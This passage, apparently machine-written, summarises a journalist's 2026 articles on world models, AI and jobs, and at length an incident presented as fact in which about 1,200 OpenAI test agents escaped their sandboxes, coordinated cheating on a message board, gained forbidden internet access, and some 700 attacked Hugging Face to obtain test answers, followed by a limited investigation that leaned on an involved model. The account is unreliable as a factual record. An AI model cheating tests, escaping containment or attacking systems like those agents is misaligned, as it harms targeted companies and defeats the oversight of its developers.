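Jackson's third prediction was that in 2026 "world models" would share "some of the spotlight" with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. World models contain an internal model of how their surroundings behave, which could help a robot, for instance, anticipate what will happen when it pushes something. Language models were still very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and Jackson thought it plausible that further progress would need world models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li were all working on the idea. Jackson did not predict that world models would replace language models.

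### Who should investigate AI companies?

By the summer of 2026, Jackson was writing about AI models that had escaped their developer's control. OpenAI had been testing agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from other systems. About 1,200 of these agents used a message board to coordinate their cheating in the test. On 11 July, around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, to get the answers.

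OpenAI had several chances to stop them. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and the board's failure on 5 July triggered a security incident. After the attack, OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening.

OpenAI then invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to investigate. Their findings came out in late August. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credited OpenAI with bringing in respected outsiders but argued that the investigation was badly inadequate. The researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They couldn't read it all, so they relied heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had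 itself been involved in the incident.

OpenAI also let the researchers examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had started earlier and continued later. They received much fuller data only near the end, and it greatly changed their understanding of what had happened. They never had access to the unreleased model that powered 95% of the agents.

Jackson and Ford accepted that some of these limits might have legitimate reasons, such as the amount of material and the short deadline. They objected that OpenAI had been able to set the limits at all. It had money and its reputation at stake, yet it chose the investigators, decided what they saw and would decide what to do about the findings. The same would be true of the next incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, agreed that the public should not have to rely on companies volunteering to share data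 or bring in outsiders.

More time would have helped the researchers, but Jackson and Ford also argued that investigations had to be quick because OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release new models. Meeting both demands would take more investigators and a right to see the data from the start. They did not settle on a way to provide that. They wrote that government control had "all sorts of potential pitfalls" and that nobody agreed on how outside monitoring should work or be enforced. They were surer that companies had to be more transparent. They also thought OpenAI's decision to pause some training was sensible, whatever its motives, and criticised Anthropic for not responding to it.

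The two journalists share the byline, so readers can't tell which arguments began with Jackson. The article shows how much the subject had changed in less than a year. The experts in Transformer's October 2025 article on cyberattacks had said that AI's results at breaking into networks were "not great".

### Jobs and public anger

The next day, Jackson wrote about the effects of AI on ordinary workers in the main essay of that week's briefing, *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026). The three shared the briefing's byline, but Jackson alone signed the essay. It began with the puzzle that most Americans disliked data centres, although few had felt much material effect from one. Jackson argued that AI would provoke far more anger once it threatened people's jobs, which they cared about more than anything else.

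Anthropic reportedly planned to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30tn, based on all the paid work its models might do. Jackson dismissed this as the sort of "pie-in-the-sky" number companies use to impress investors, but pointed out that capturing even a tiny fraction of it would affect a great many workers. AI had not yet caused mass unemployment. Altman had recently admitted that he had expected transformative AI too soon, but Jackson noted that Altman blamed slow adoption by companies and society rather than any weakness in the models. Jackson thought the models were already good enough to replace some jobs.

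Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had just written that many jobs would "disappear forever", with customer support, software engineering and paralegal work among the first. Gates proposed taxing robot labour and the use of AI models, and reserving some jobs for humans. The industry's suggestions included a universal basic income and giving the public a stake in AI companies. Jackson considered most of them vague, and expected people to lose work long before any government seriously considered adopting them.

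Jackson warned that the hostility towards data centres would be "merely a taster" if nobody found a way to soften the blow. A backlash can be both furious and unsuccessful, so this warning is consistent with the headline on Weldon's article. The anger had not become decisive in elections by the autumn. Hashim and colleagues cited an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue to their vote. That result is compatible with Jackson's argument, which depends on AI affecting people's own work first. Jackson called for preparations to begin soon but did not say which policy would be best.
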